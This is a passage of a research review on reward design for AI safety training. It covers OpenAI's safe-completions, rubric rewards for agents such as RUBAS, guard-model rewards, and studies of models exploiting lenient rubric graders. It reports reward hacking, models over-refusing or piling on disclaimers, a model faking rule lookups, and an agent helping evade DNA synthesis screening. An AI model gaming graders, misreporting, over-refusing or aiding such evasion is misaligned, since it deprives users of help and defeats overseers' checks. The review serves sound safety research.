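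The most striking result is on the biological prompts, where 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity (11.0 and 3.7 per cent respectively), compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. These are shares of the *unsafe* answers only, and GPT-5 gave fewer of those as well, so the overall drop in serious failures was larger than the drop in these shares. If, say, 20 per cent of o3's answers and 10 per cent of GPT-5's had been unsafe, about 8.5 per cent of all o3's answers and 1.5 per cent of all GPT-5's would have been moderately or highly harmful.

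### Reviewers who had not seen the policy

The automatic safety scores are partly circular, as they were for Rule-Based Rewards, because language models applied OpenAI's policies in both training and testing.

To check the results, OpenAI recruited people with a good record on office and research tasks to judge answers to 2,000 of the prompts on illicit behaviour. Three to five people compared each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They did not see OpenAI's policy and rated safety from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe) by their own standards. In the table, a rating of 2 or 3 counts as safe. The last column leaves out ties.

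| Model | Rated safe | Average safety rating | Judged more helpful than its pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 2.51 | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 2.57 | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 2.46 | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 2.59 | 56% |

The reviewers agreed with the automatic graders about the direction of both changes. In the controlled pair, the safety improvement was statistically significant but small, and the helpfulness improvement was large. Safe-completion training also cut the share of answers with the worst safety rating by a third, and GPT-5's share was half that of o3.

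OpenAI asked the reviewers which answer best balanced helpfulness with avoiding harm, and they clearly favoured the safe-completion model in both pairs. This question was the most relevant to the method, and the reviewers had no stake in OpenAI's rules.

The average safety rating rose by 0.06 in the controlled pair and by 0.13 between o3 and GPT-5. If safe-completion training has about the same effect in larger models, it accounts for roughly half of the improvement that the reviewers saw from o3 to GPT-5. This estimate is crude, but it reflects the method's effect better than the full 0.13 does.

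People without specialist training are good judges of whether an answer helps a shoplifter, but they are probably worse at noticing a detail in a biology answer that an expert would have left out. Partial answers carry the most risk in cases like the second, and the study's only evidence about such mistakes is the automatic severity ratings.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI included safe-completions in every model of the GPT-5 family, not only the reasoning model. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December for GPT-5.2, describes the overall approach to safety as "largely the same", so the reward had probably not changed much by then.

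By September 2026, OpenAI was also using "safe completion" as the name of a metric. In August, it still put its safety tests for GPT-5.6 under the heading "Disallowed Content". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the same kind of test under "Safe Completions", as do two OpenAI documents from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The main measure for Astra, the "safe completion rate", is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions are not disallowed. It corresponds to safety (s) without helpfulness (h), so a bare refusal passes, although the method was designed to discourage bare refusals.

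OpenAI measures needless refusals separately, and it reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in both respects. Astra was also less likely to add excessive or judgemental caveats. Tracking these caveats is useful because a reward for safe partial help could easily produce a model that lectures users when answering harmless questions.

The evaluation for agents scores the actions a model takes as well as its final reply. This is a natural extension of the GPT-5 approach, since an agent can take a harmful action, such as making a fraudulent payment, and still end with a harmless reply. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists "our grading during reinforcement learning" among the things that improved Astra's alignment, but doesn't explain what changed. A heading and a metric aren't enough to show that OpenAI still multiplies the same two scores. It may have changed the formula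 since GPT-5 or added other rewards to it.

#### Refusals return for high-risk users

Some later changes move back towards judging who is asking. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. For users known or predicted to be under 18, Astra applies stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders. Tests also check whether Astra notices signs of harmful intent that emerge gradually over a conversation.

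This doesn't repeat the mistake made with o3, because a record of someone's behaviour is much harder to fake than the wording of one prompt. But it does suggest that judging the output alone was not enough, at least for models with Astra's skills. Astra was the first model OpenAI released that reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Even partial help from such a model could be valuable to an attacker.

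OpenAI measures resistance to cyber jailbreaks by counting refusals. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the increase to new training techniques for robustness.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI noticed both new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, then adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz credited the company for reporting this plainly and noted that the adjustment only partly fixed the problem.

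### When the alternative is also harmful

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's training with a different reward, but they can test the finished models. SecureBio, an independent group that evaluates biological risks, describes such tests in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In one test, SecureBio asked an agent to get round the screening meant to stop companies from synthesising dangerous DNA. It ran the test on several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one without OpenAI's separate biological classifiers, which normally block such requests whatever the model does.

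An early version without the classifiers refused only 2.1 per cent of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio points out that this reduces the direct risk, but that the user could apply the same approach to a harmful sequence.

A reward for safe alternatives can be expected to produce this kind of mistake. If a safety grader recognizes that the sequence is harmless but misses that the technique is transferable, the answer gets both a high s and a high h. A grader that applied the facilitation standard correctly would give it a low s.

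There is no direct evidence that the reward was responsible, though. SecureBio describes the versions it tested as sharing the same underlying checkpoint with different safeguards, so the configuration may have been the cause. A week after receiving the preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request. SecureBio still wants the model itself to refuse, because attackers may get past the classifiers and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

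A metric from Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, would catch this sort of failure more directly. They define a *leakage rate*, which is the unsafe share of the responses that offer an alternative. The share of all responses that offer a *safe* alternative is then

safe alternatives = responses with an alternative × (1 − leakage rate)

If 80 per cent of a model's responses to harmful requests offer an alternative and a tenth of those are unsafe, 72 per cent of all the responses are safe and offer an alternative. Another 8 per cent look constructive but do harm, which would not be apparent from counting only refusals or only alternatives.

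Kwon and colleagues tested small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, not GPT-5, and changed the models' internal activity during writing without further training. Their method pushes the model towards refusing at the start of an answer, then increasingly towards explaining and suggesting something safe. This produced more constructive responses to harmful requests while preserving performance on harmless ones, especially in models that otherwise tended to give short refusals. Safe-completions may therefore not always require a new reward, although OpenAI's approach has the advantage that a grader checks each answer against the specification during training.

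## RUBAS: rubric rewards for tool-using agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools to do things like search files, send emails or make payments. It reads the result of each tool call and decides what to do next. A safety reward for agents, like OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, has to cover the whole run, including each tool call and its arguments (the values passed to the tool), because an agent can take a harmful action and still end with a harmless message.

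In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University and Huawei, built such a reward from a rubric. They also trained the same models with two simpler safety rewards, so the paper is a rare direct comparison between kinds of reward.

### Harm along the way

The timing of an agent's refusal matters, as well as whether it refuses. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a web page. One agent refuses at once. Another follows the instruction until it reaches a page asking for the user's password, and only then refuses. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* that a single score for the whole run can rate these two agents about equally, because both end up refusing.

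To address this, researchers at Microsoft Research went back to preference comparisons. The model in training produced four runs for each task, a language model compared every pair, and each run earned one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way refused 87 per cent of harmful tasks, compared with 79 per cent when each run received a single score. Attacks through instructions planted in the prompt succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent under single scores.

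So comparisons are still useful for agents. But Agarwal and colleagues tested them only against a single score for everything the agent did, whereas a rubric can have separate criteria for separate steps.

### From answer keys to rubrics

RUBAS borrows its method from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used language models to write a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, then trained Qwen2.5-7B with a grader's verdicts as the reward. A verifiable reward is the special case in which the rubric's only criterion is whether the response matches the known answer.

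Rubrics written for each question worked better than a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "is concise". Drawing on expertise also helped. On 1,000 held-out medical conversations, a model trained on plain 1-to-10 ratings scored 23.9 per cent. Training with rubrics raised this to 32.0 per cent when they were written without an expert's answer, and to 35.9 per cent when they were written with one. Training with a grader that compared answers with the expert's, without a rubric, gave 31.7 per cent, so much of the improvement apparently came from the expert's answer.

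### How RUBAS scores a run

Loye and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to generate 2,353 tasks across 82 simulated environments and 805 tools. The tasks include 2,000 that are *harmful*, 235 that are *sensitive* (legitimate, but could easily cause damage) and 118 that are *benign*. GPT-5.1 also wrote a rubric for each task, with yes-or-no criteria in up to four dimensions: tool use, arguments, the final response and helpfulness.

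Each dimension gets a score between −1 and 1, and the reward is their weighted average:

r_i = 2 × (weighted share of the criteria in dimension i that the run meets) − 1

R = Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i

The weights w_i depend on the type of task. On benign tasks, helpfulness has a weight of 3 and the other dimensions have 0.5 each, while on harmful tasks helpfulness has a weight of 0.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the June payslips to the company's accountant. This is a sensitive task, and an invented rubric for it might read:

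- *Tool use (weight 2.5):* looks up the accountant's address; deletes nothing.
- *Arguments (2.0):* sends to the right address; attaches only the June payslips.
- *Response (1.5):* doesn't refuse; doesn't print anyone's bank details.
- *Helpfulness (2.5):* the email goes out.

The careful agent meets every criterion. The careless agent guesses the address, happens to be right, and attaches the whole year's payslips. The third agent refuses and passes both argument checks because it sends nothing. The last two columns give the scores under the simpler rewards that Loye and colleagues tested.

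| Run | Tool use | Arguments | Response | Helpfulness | Rubric | Rule | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Careless | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.06 | 0 | 1 |

The *rule* reward depends only on the broad features of a run. On a sensitive task, it gives 1 if the agent calls at least one tool and uses only tools from a safe list, so the careless run gets 1. The *guard* reward comes from Qwen3Guard, a guard model made by Alibaba's Qwen team, which is given the user's request and the agent's final message. The final messages of all three runs are harmless, so each run gets 1 and GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from.

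The rubric ranks the runs correctly, but if these three runs formed a GRPO group, their mean would be 0.47 and the careless run's advantage would be zero, so training would not discourage sending out eleven months of other people's salaries. RUBAS partly addresses this by marking some criteria as non-negotiable, so that breaking one gives the whole dimension a penalty score. If the penalty is −1 and the rule about attachments is non-negotiable, the careless run's score drops to 0.24, below the new mean of 0.39.

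On harmful tasks, the rewards differ in how they treat the timing of a refusal. Suppose only tool use (weight 3) and response (weight 2.5) count toward the rubric score. An agent that refuses immediately scores 1, one that makes the forbidden call and then refuses scores −0.09, and one that complies scores −1. The rule reward gives these runs 1, 0 and 0, and the guard would probably give 1, 1 and −1. Only the rubric scores the late refusal between the other two runs, although a single score was supposed to be unable to do this.

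#### A rubric that mostly needs no grader

In RUBAS, a language model writes the rubric, and ordinary code checks whether the agent meets it. The code can check which tools the agent called, in what order and with what values, and can search the final message for forbidden patterns. The one exception is the criterion "must refuse", for which RUBAS uses Qwen3Guard to recognise refusals.

This makes RUBAS closer to a set of unit tests than to OpenAI's judge for o1. It is possible because agents make tool calls, which are structured data, unlike a paragraph of advice.

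RUBAS adds two fixed terms. A run that hits the length limit gets −0.5 regardless of what the model did, and a run with no reasoning in its final response loses 0.6. The second penalty is a precaution against a model learning to skip its reasoning as a shortcut to a safe score.

### Results on three models

Loye and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion but uses only 3 billion for each token. They also tried two methods without reinforcement learning: fine-tuning on safe example runs, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward. Each DPO pair consisted of the best and worst of 12 runs according to the RUBAS rubric.

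In the table, "risk" is the average failure rate on four safety benchmarks, so lower is better. "Tools" is accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of ordinary tool use.

| Training | Qwen3-8B risk | Tools | Qwen3-14B risk | Tools | GLM risk | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| Rule reward | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
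| Guard reward | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| DPO | 37.6 | 60.7 | 11.8 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.1 | 57.6 | 38.1 | 57.0 | 36.8 | 65.0 |
| RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 | 28.2 | 71.0 |

On the 8B model, the rubric is clearly the best method, and it reduces tool-use performance about as much as the two simple rewards do. On the 14B model, it beats the rule reward by 1.6 points. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so this lead could easily be noise.

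The rubric's benefit also varies by benchmark, which the average doesn't show. On AgentHarm, which consists of openly malicious requests, the rule reward and the rubric both cut the 8B model's harm to zero. The clearest gap is on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers ten kinds of failure, many of them in ordinary-looking tasks. The 8B model's failure rate there was 29.4 per cent with the rule reward and 16.3 per cent with the rubric, while the 14B model's was 26.1 and 21.0 per cent. RUBAS took most of its tool names, but not its prompts, from this benchmark and wrote new code for the tools. This overlap may inflate the scores of all the trained models, but it shouldn't favour the rubric over the other two rewards, which used the same tasks.

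In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for "unnecessary files and apps" to be cleared from a phone. The models trained with the rule reward, with the guard reward and by fine-tuning each deleted a camera app and the user's banking app. The RUBAS model asked which apps to delete. Loye and colleagues credit it with detecting the risk of data loss, but its reasoning doesn't mention that risk. Its stated reason for asking was that no tool could show the apps' sizes, and the other models' runs show that this was wrong. Asking was the right behaviour, but the example is poor evidence that the model understood why.

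### The runs that collapsed

After training with either of the simple rewards, GLM-4.7-Flash repeated itself or stopped calling tools, and its score for ordinary tool use fell to zero. DPO had the same effect on GLM and Qwen3-14B. The researchers repeated each failed run with two more random seeds and got the same result every time.

The collapsed models have some of the lowest risk scores in the table because they can't use their tools and so can do little harm with them. Similarly, OpenAI's model that refused everything had a perfect safety record.

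RUBAS slightly improved GLM's tool use but reduced risk by only 8.9 points. Direct prompt injection attacks succeeded about 70 per cent of the time both before and after training. Loye and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that fine-tuning may disturb how GLM routes harmful inputs between its specialised sub-networks, or that 3 billion active parameters are too few for the model to learn safer behaviour.

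The RUBAS paper attributes the collapses under the simple rewards to coarse feedback, which is plausible. The guard reward gives full marks on every kind of task for a harmless message and no action, so it doesn't encourage GLM to use a tool. The rule reward does require a tool call on sensitive and benign tasks, but those make up only 15 per cent of the data. However, the rubric was not the only difference. The formulas for the two simple rewards also lack RUBAS's penalty for empty reasoning, and no run adds that penalty to either of them.

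DPO used the same rubric as RUBAS and did far worse, which suggests that a good reward is not enough if the model never gets feedback on its own latest mistakes. This comparison also needs caution, because all the preference pairs came from Qwen3-8B, so GLM and Qwen3-14B were learning from another model's runs. On Qwen3-8B itself, DPO lowered both risk and tool use without a collapse.

#### Which dimensions mattered

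Removing one dimension at a time showed that the final response mattered most for safety, even though the case for RUBAS rests on actions. The safety score (100 minus risk) fell by 12.0 points without the response dimension and by 5.7 without the tool-use dimension. A likely reason is that the response dimension contains the "must refuse" criterion. But removing the argument dimension raised safety by 6.2 points and cut tool accuracy by 3.8. Checks on arguments seem to train a model to act properly, and a model that acts more has more chances to fail a safety benchmark.

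### Safety as a verifiable label

A developer could skip the rubric and label each prompt harmful or benign. The right behaviour is then to refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest, and a program can check that almost as easily as a sum. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, trained small chat models like this. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the reward is

- on a harmful prompt: +r_a for a refusal, 0 otherwise
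- on a benign prompt: −r_a for a refusal, and max(z, 0) for an answer

where r_a is a fixed amount and z is the answer's helpfulness score, normalised within its group as in GRPO. The program recognises refusals by matching stock phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply".

Suppose a benign prompt gets one refusal and three answers, with helpfulness scores of −1, 1, 3 and 5 respectively. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the three answers have z-values of −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With r_a at 1, the rewards are −1 for the refusal and 0, 0.45 and 1.34 for the answers. Because negative z-values are set to 0 for answers, a poor answer earns no reward but always scores higher than a needless refusal.

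After fewer than 200 training steps, the success rate of PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 67.7 to 4.6 per cent. The model also answered slightly more harmless questions that look dangerous (91.3 per cent, up from 88.9). The 7B model answered slightly fewer of these questions than before training, and Llama 3.2's score in school mathematics fell by 8.3 points. The jailbreak figures are a little circular because the evaluation applied the same refusal check as the reward before using a guard model.

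For flagrantly harmful requests, few methods cost less than this one. But the label describes the prompt, so the model can only learn whether to refuse. A question about how thieves get into cars must be labelled either harmful or harmless, and the ideal answer to anything labelled harmful is a stock refusal. OpenAI set out to replace this behaviour with safe-completions.

#### When the label comes from a guard model

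A guard model can label the answer instead of the prompt. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tests two rewards based on such labels on Qwen3-4B, using only harmful training prompts. The *guard-only* reward is 1 if Qwen3Guard labels both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The *hybrid* reward uses a separate model's helpfulness score, but caps it at −10 for unsafe content and at −5 for a refusal.

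The table shows the results in thinking mode. Two models that were not used in the reward scored safety. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science.

| Reward | Safe, Qwen3-235B as judge | Safe, WildGuard as judge | Refusals | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
| Guard-only | 99.7% | 100% | 95.2% | 53.1% |
| Hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 51.2% |

With the guard-only reward, the model learned to refuse nearly everything. The hybrid reward kept refusals rare, even though 2,000 of the 2,210 test prompts are harmful. If the refusal rate was measured on all of these prompts, the model must have learned to give safe replies to harmful requests without refusing, much like GPT-5. The two judges differ by 14 points on how safe those replies are, but they hardly differ on refusals.

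The disagreement is unsurprising because some policies allow content that others forbid. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for such content. Counting prompts with this label as unsafe raises the 4B version's F1 score on one public dataset from 76.3 to 90.8, but lowers it on another from 80.7 to 68.3. A binary label always reflects someone's policy, and an off-the-shelf guard model's policy may differ from the developer's.

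*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) combines Qwen3Guard's verdicts with a few checks in the style of OpenAI's rule-based rewards. A safe answer to a sensitive prompt earns 0.5, and complying earns another 1.0. The model in training can look up safety rules with a tool. It loses 0.4 for each faulty lookup and gets no reward if it makes up a rule and presents it as a lookup result, which some models did. Adding scores together carries a common risk, in this case that an unsafe answer to a sensitive prompt could earn 1.0 and a safe refusal only 0.5.

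### Two opposite rewards for reasoning

AlphaAlign leaves the chain of thought alone. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, score it, despite the risk that a model learns to hide bad intentions there. On harmful prompts their reward adds four scores between 0 and 1:

R = R_sr + R_nm + R_c + R_u

The four rewards are for an explicit safety assessment in the reasoning (sr), no malicious content in either the reasoning or the answer (nm), consistency between the two (c), and useful advice in the answer (u). The title calls these rewards "verifiable", but GPT-4o assigns the scores by following notes that another model writes for each prompt, so in practice this is a rubric.

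On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SAVeR² averaged 92.8 on safety, against 78.7 for GRPO with a single safe-or-unsafe signal and 67.8 for AlphaAlign. Most of that lead comes from one benchmark that checks whether the reasoning identifies the risk, and the average counts it twice, once directly and once inside a combined score. On the six measures of final answers alone, the averages are 97.8 for SAVeR², 94.2 for the single signal and 84.9 for AlphaAlign. Compared with the single signal, the extra scores made the model much better at explaining the risk but made its answers only slightly safer.

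The rubric rewards didn't prevent over-refusal. The SAVeR² model refused 47.7 per cent of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones when its training included no such prompts, compared with 4.7 per cent before any safety training. Adding them to the training, with rewards for recognising them as harmless and answering well, reduced the refusal rate to 22.3 per cent but lowered the safety score by about three points.

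Sun and colleagues train the model on mathematics and code alongside safety. At each step, they compute one update for safety and another for reasoning. To keep safety training from interfering with reasoning, they remove any part of the safety update that opposes the reasoning update. For example, if the reasoning update is (0, 1) and the safety update is (1, −1), the safety update becomes (1, 0). The model scored 93.1 per cent on a set of mathematics problems with this step and 90.6 per cent without it. They also applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter R1, where the share of answers with sound safety reasoning rose from 38.0 to 73.0 per cent.

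Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, reward almost the reverse. They argue that safety reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made, so the model never works out whether an ambiguous request is innocent. On harmful prompts they therefore reward *harmful* reasoning, up to a cap of 0.3, followed by a safe answer. Reasoning with a harm score of 0.25 would earn 0.25, and an answer with a harm score of 0.02 would earn 0.98.

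Adding these into one reward for the whole response failed. The reasoning grew more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts got worse. Training worked when each part had its own reward and its own GRPO advantage. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, which supplied the starting model, had already found that separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts worked better than a single preference score for both.

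The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer, while a model rewarded only for its answer scored 0.892. The measure is a quadratic mean, which gives relatively high scores to models that do well on only one of the two, so a model that refused everything would score 0.71. More convincingly, the model gave safer answers than the alternatives when an attacker wrote the start of its reasoning. A developer who shows users the chain of thought could hardly use this method, because the model would write out the harmful plan before declining to help with it.

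### When a rubric is worth writing

For a chatbot that mainly has to refuse obviously harmful requests, a label and a helpfulness score provide most of the benefit of a rubric, as long as the training data include enough harmless prompts. A rubric is most useful when the request is legitimate and the danger is in how the agent carries it out, as in the payslips example. Neither a label on that prompt nor a verdict on the final message would help there.

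RUBAS takes little compute to run because code does nearly all the checking. A full run on Qwen3-8B took about 3.5 hours on eight GPUs. Most of the extra work is writing a rubric for every task and creating environments simple enough for code to check. Loye and colleagues generated theirs, and acknowledge that real users' intentions and the side effects of live tools may be much harder to determine.

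To test the quality of GPT-5.1's rubrics, people corrected them for 200 tasks. On the scale from −1 to 1, the corrections changed a task's average score by 0.07 for harmful tasks, 0.14 for benign ones and 0.19 for sensitive ones. The corrected rubrics were generally stricter. GPT-5.1 was therefore least reliable, and usually too lenient, on the sensitive tasks that most need a rubric, so human review would help most there.

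## How models exploit rubric graders

A lenient rubric does more damage in training than in an exam, because the model makes thousands of attempts and each undeserved reward makes similar answers more likely.

Learned reward models have the same problem. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that when a model trains against one for a long time, the true quality of its answers rises and then falls, as summarised in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this over-optimisation. To avoid it, DeepSeek trained R1 with its learned reward models for only 400 steps.

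Several studies from 2026 find that models over-optimise rubric rewards too, even though the grader works from written criteria and anyone can check each of its verdicts. Most of these studies used medical and scientific questions, so applying their findings to safety rewards takes some inference.

### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 scientific ones. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each subject, they trained once with a weak grader and once with a strong one, with all other settings the same. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, a tempting choice because it is cheap, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B.

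A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no influence on training, then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Any difference between the panel's scores and the training grader's must come from how each applied the rubric. The panel can be wrong too, but its members agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts tend to agree with one another.

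The researchers compared saved copies of the model 25 training steps apart. They took the criteria that the training grader credited in the later copy's answers but not in the earlier copy's, and checked these new marks with the panel:

exploitation rate = (weight of new marks that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all new marks)

Suppose the grader newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. The panel accepts the one worth 5, unanimously rejects the one worth 3, and splits two to one against the one worth 2. Only unanimous rejections count as exploitation, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30 per cent. The measure is deliberately conservative because it excludes split verdicts like the third.

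In the table, "undeserved marks" is the share of all verdicts in which the grader credited a criterion but most of the panel did not, measured on the untrained model's answers.

| Grader | Subject | Undeserved marks before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
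| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The jump from 10 to 65 per cent is less dramatic than it looks, because the two columns of percentages measure different things. The exploitation rate covers only new marks, and undeserved ones make up a larger share as real improvements run out. But the answers also got worse by an outside measure, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics from physicians. Under the weak grader, the model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, although the training reward kept rising. Under the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

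Training larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, produced better answers but didn't reduce exploitation. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, their exploitation rates rose by about 25 percentage points, as the small model's had.

A better grader helps. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved marks as GPT-OSS-120B during training. (In OpenAI's 2024 experiments, larger graders also helped, mainly by reducing over-refusal.) Even so, the panel unanimously rejected at least 15 per cent of the strong grader's new marks.

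### What the graders got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models describe and sort all 53,447 undeserved marks. Three kinds of mistake account for them in roughly equal shares. Take an invented rubric for a question about a squeaky bicycle chain:

- *Partial credit (36.0 per cent).* The rubric requires the answer to recommend cleaning the chain and drying it. The answer mentions only cleaning and still gets the mark.
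- *Reading between the lines (34.6 per cent).* The rubric requires an explanation that oil on a dirty chain traps grit. The answer recommends cleaning the chain before oiling it but doesn't say why.
- *Loose matching (29.4 per cent).* The rubric requires a lubricant made for chains. The answer suggests "a good household oil".

The proportions barely changed during training and barely differed between subjects or graders, so the strong grader apparently made the same kinds of mistake, but less often. Both graders had explicit instructions to withhold the mark if any part of a criterion was unmet, so such instructions are evidently not enough to prevent these mistakes.

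Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should work better. The propositions in OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards mostly covered one thing each, which should keep a model from getting full marks for meeting only part of a criterion. OpenAI's anti-scheming specification is more vulnerable because one of its rules requires the model to both refuse and report the problem. If a grader gave full marks for the refusal alone, the model would learn to skip the report.

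#### Knowing when to stop

Few developers can afford to have three frontier models grade every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no grader. They show the model in training the rubric, let it write answers, and then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

gap = average per token of [log p(answer, given the prompt) − log p(answer, given the prompt and rubric)]

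The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to meet the rubrics' criteria unprompted. In every run, it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. Under the weak graders, the training reward did not indicate this peak because it kept rising.

Stopping at that point limits the damage but doesn't improve the model. In the same experiment, the untrained model scored about 0.75 with the panel in medicine when its prompt included the rubric, while the model trained under the weak grader never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. A developer can't write a new rubric for every question a user asks, but it can put a general safety specification in every prompt if it is willing to pay for the extra text.

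### When the rubric is at fault

All of this concerns *grader error*, where the grader misapplies a criterion. A better grader can't fix *rubric error*, where the grader applies every criterion correctly but the criteria together describe a good answer poorly.

Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical model trained under the strong grader with answers from the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

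The table shows the judges' average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and made more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics encouraged this because about 90 per cent of their weight rewarded including something, while less than 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list ten facts that an answer about anaemia should contain, but they cannot list every way it might mislead.

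This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody retrained the model with rebalanced weights. The judging also wasn't entirely neutral, because the "rubric-free" instructions were themselves a written standard. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible, but it counts directly against the trained model's habits. No doctors compared the answers. The result shows that the rubrics left out things that another reasonable standard includes, and that training made the omission harmful.

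#### More warnings, no more safety

Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider before taking action, made up about 8 per cent of the rubrics' weight. The untrained model met 25.6 per cent of these criteria by weight and the fully trained model met 60.4 per cent, the largest rise of any category. The figures combine several judges' verdicts, so the rise probably reflects actual disclaimers rather than a quirk of the training grader.

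Yet the judges' safety rating fell from 5.76 to 5.61. The drop is too small to show that the answers became more dangerous. But the rating explicitly accounted for missing warnings, so it should have risen if the extra warnings had been needed. The same model also added disclaimers on HealthBench prompts, where its safety rating barely changed, from 5.11 before training to 5.14 after.

Of the medical results, this one transfers most easily to safety rewards. If a safety rubric mostly lists things to include, such as a warning, a helpline or a note about the law, a model can raise its safety score by adding them to every response. OpenAI's GPT-4 rubric for medical and legal advice had such a requirement. A rubric that mostly lists things to avoid rewards refusals, which avoid nearly all of them, as in the toothache example. A developer needs both kinds of criteria and should also measure something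 that neither rewards, such as how often the model lectures users who ask harmless questions.

#### Rubrics that reward a made-up answer

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, studied rubric error without training a model. They wrote questions that ask for a firm conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence includes no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", apparently on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. An answer written to satisfy this rubric scored 100 out of 100. An honest answer explaining that nobody could work out the figure from this evidence scored 36.

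The researchers had eleven models write rubrics for 150 such questions. Claude Opus 5, one of the eleven, then tried to write a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as an honest one. It succeeded on 8 per cent of the questions against its own rubrics, the lowest rate, and on 26 per cent against GPT-5.4-mini's, the highest. On 45 harder questions, it never succeeded against reference rubrics that correctly stated what the evidence supported, so good rubrics were possible even for those questions.

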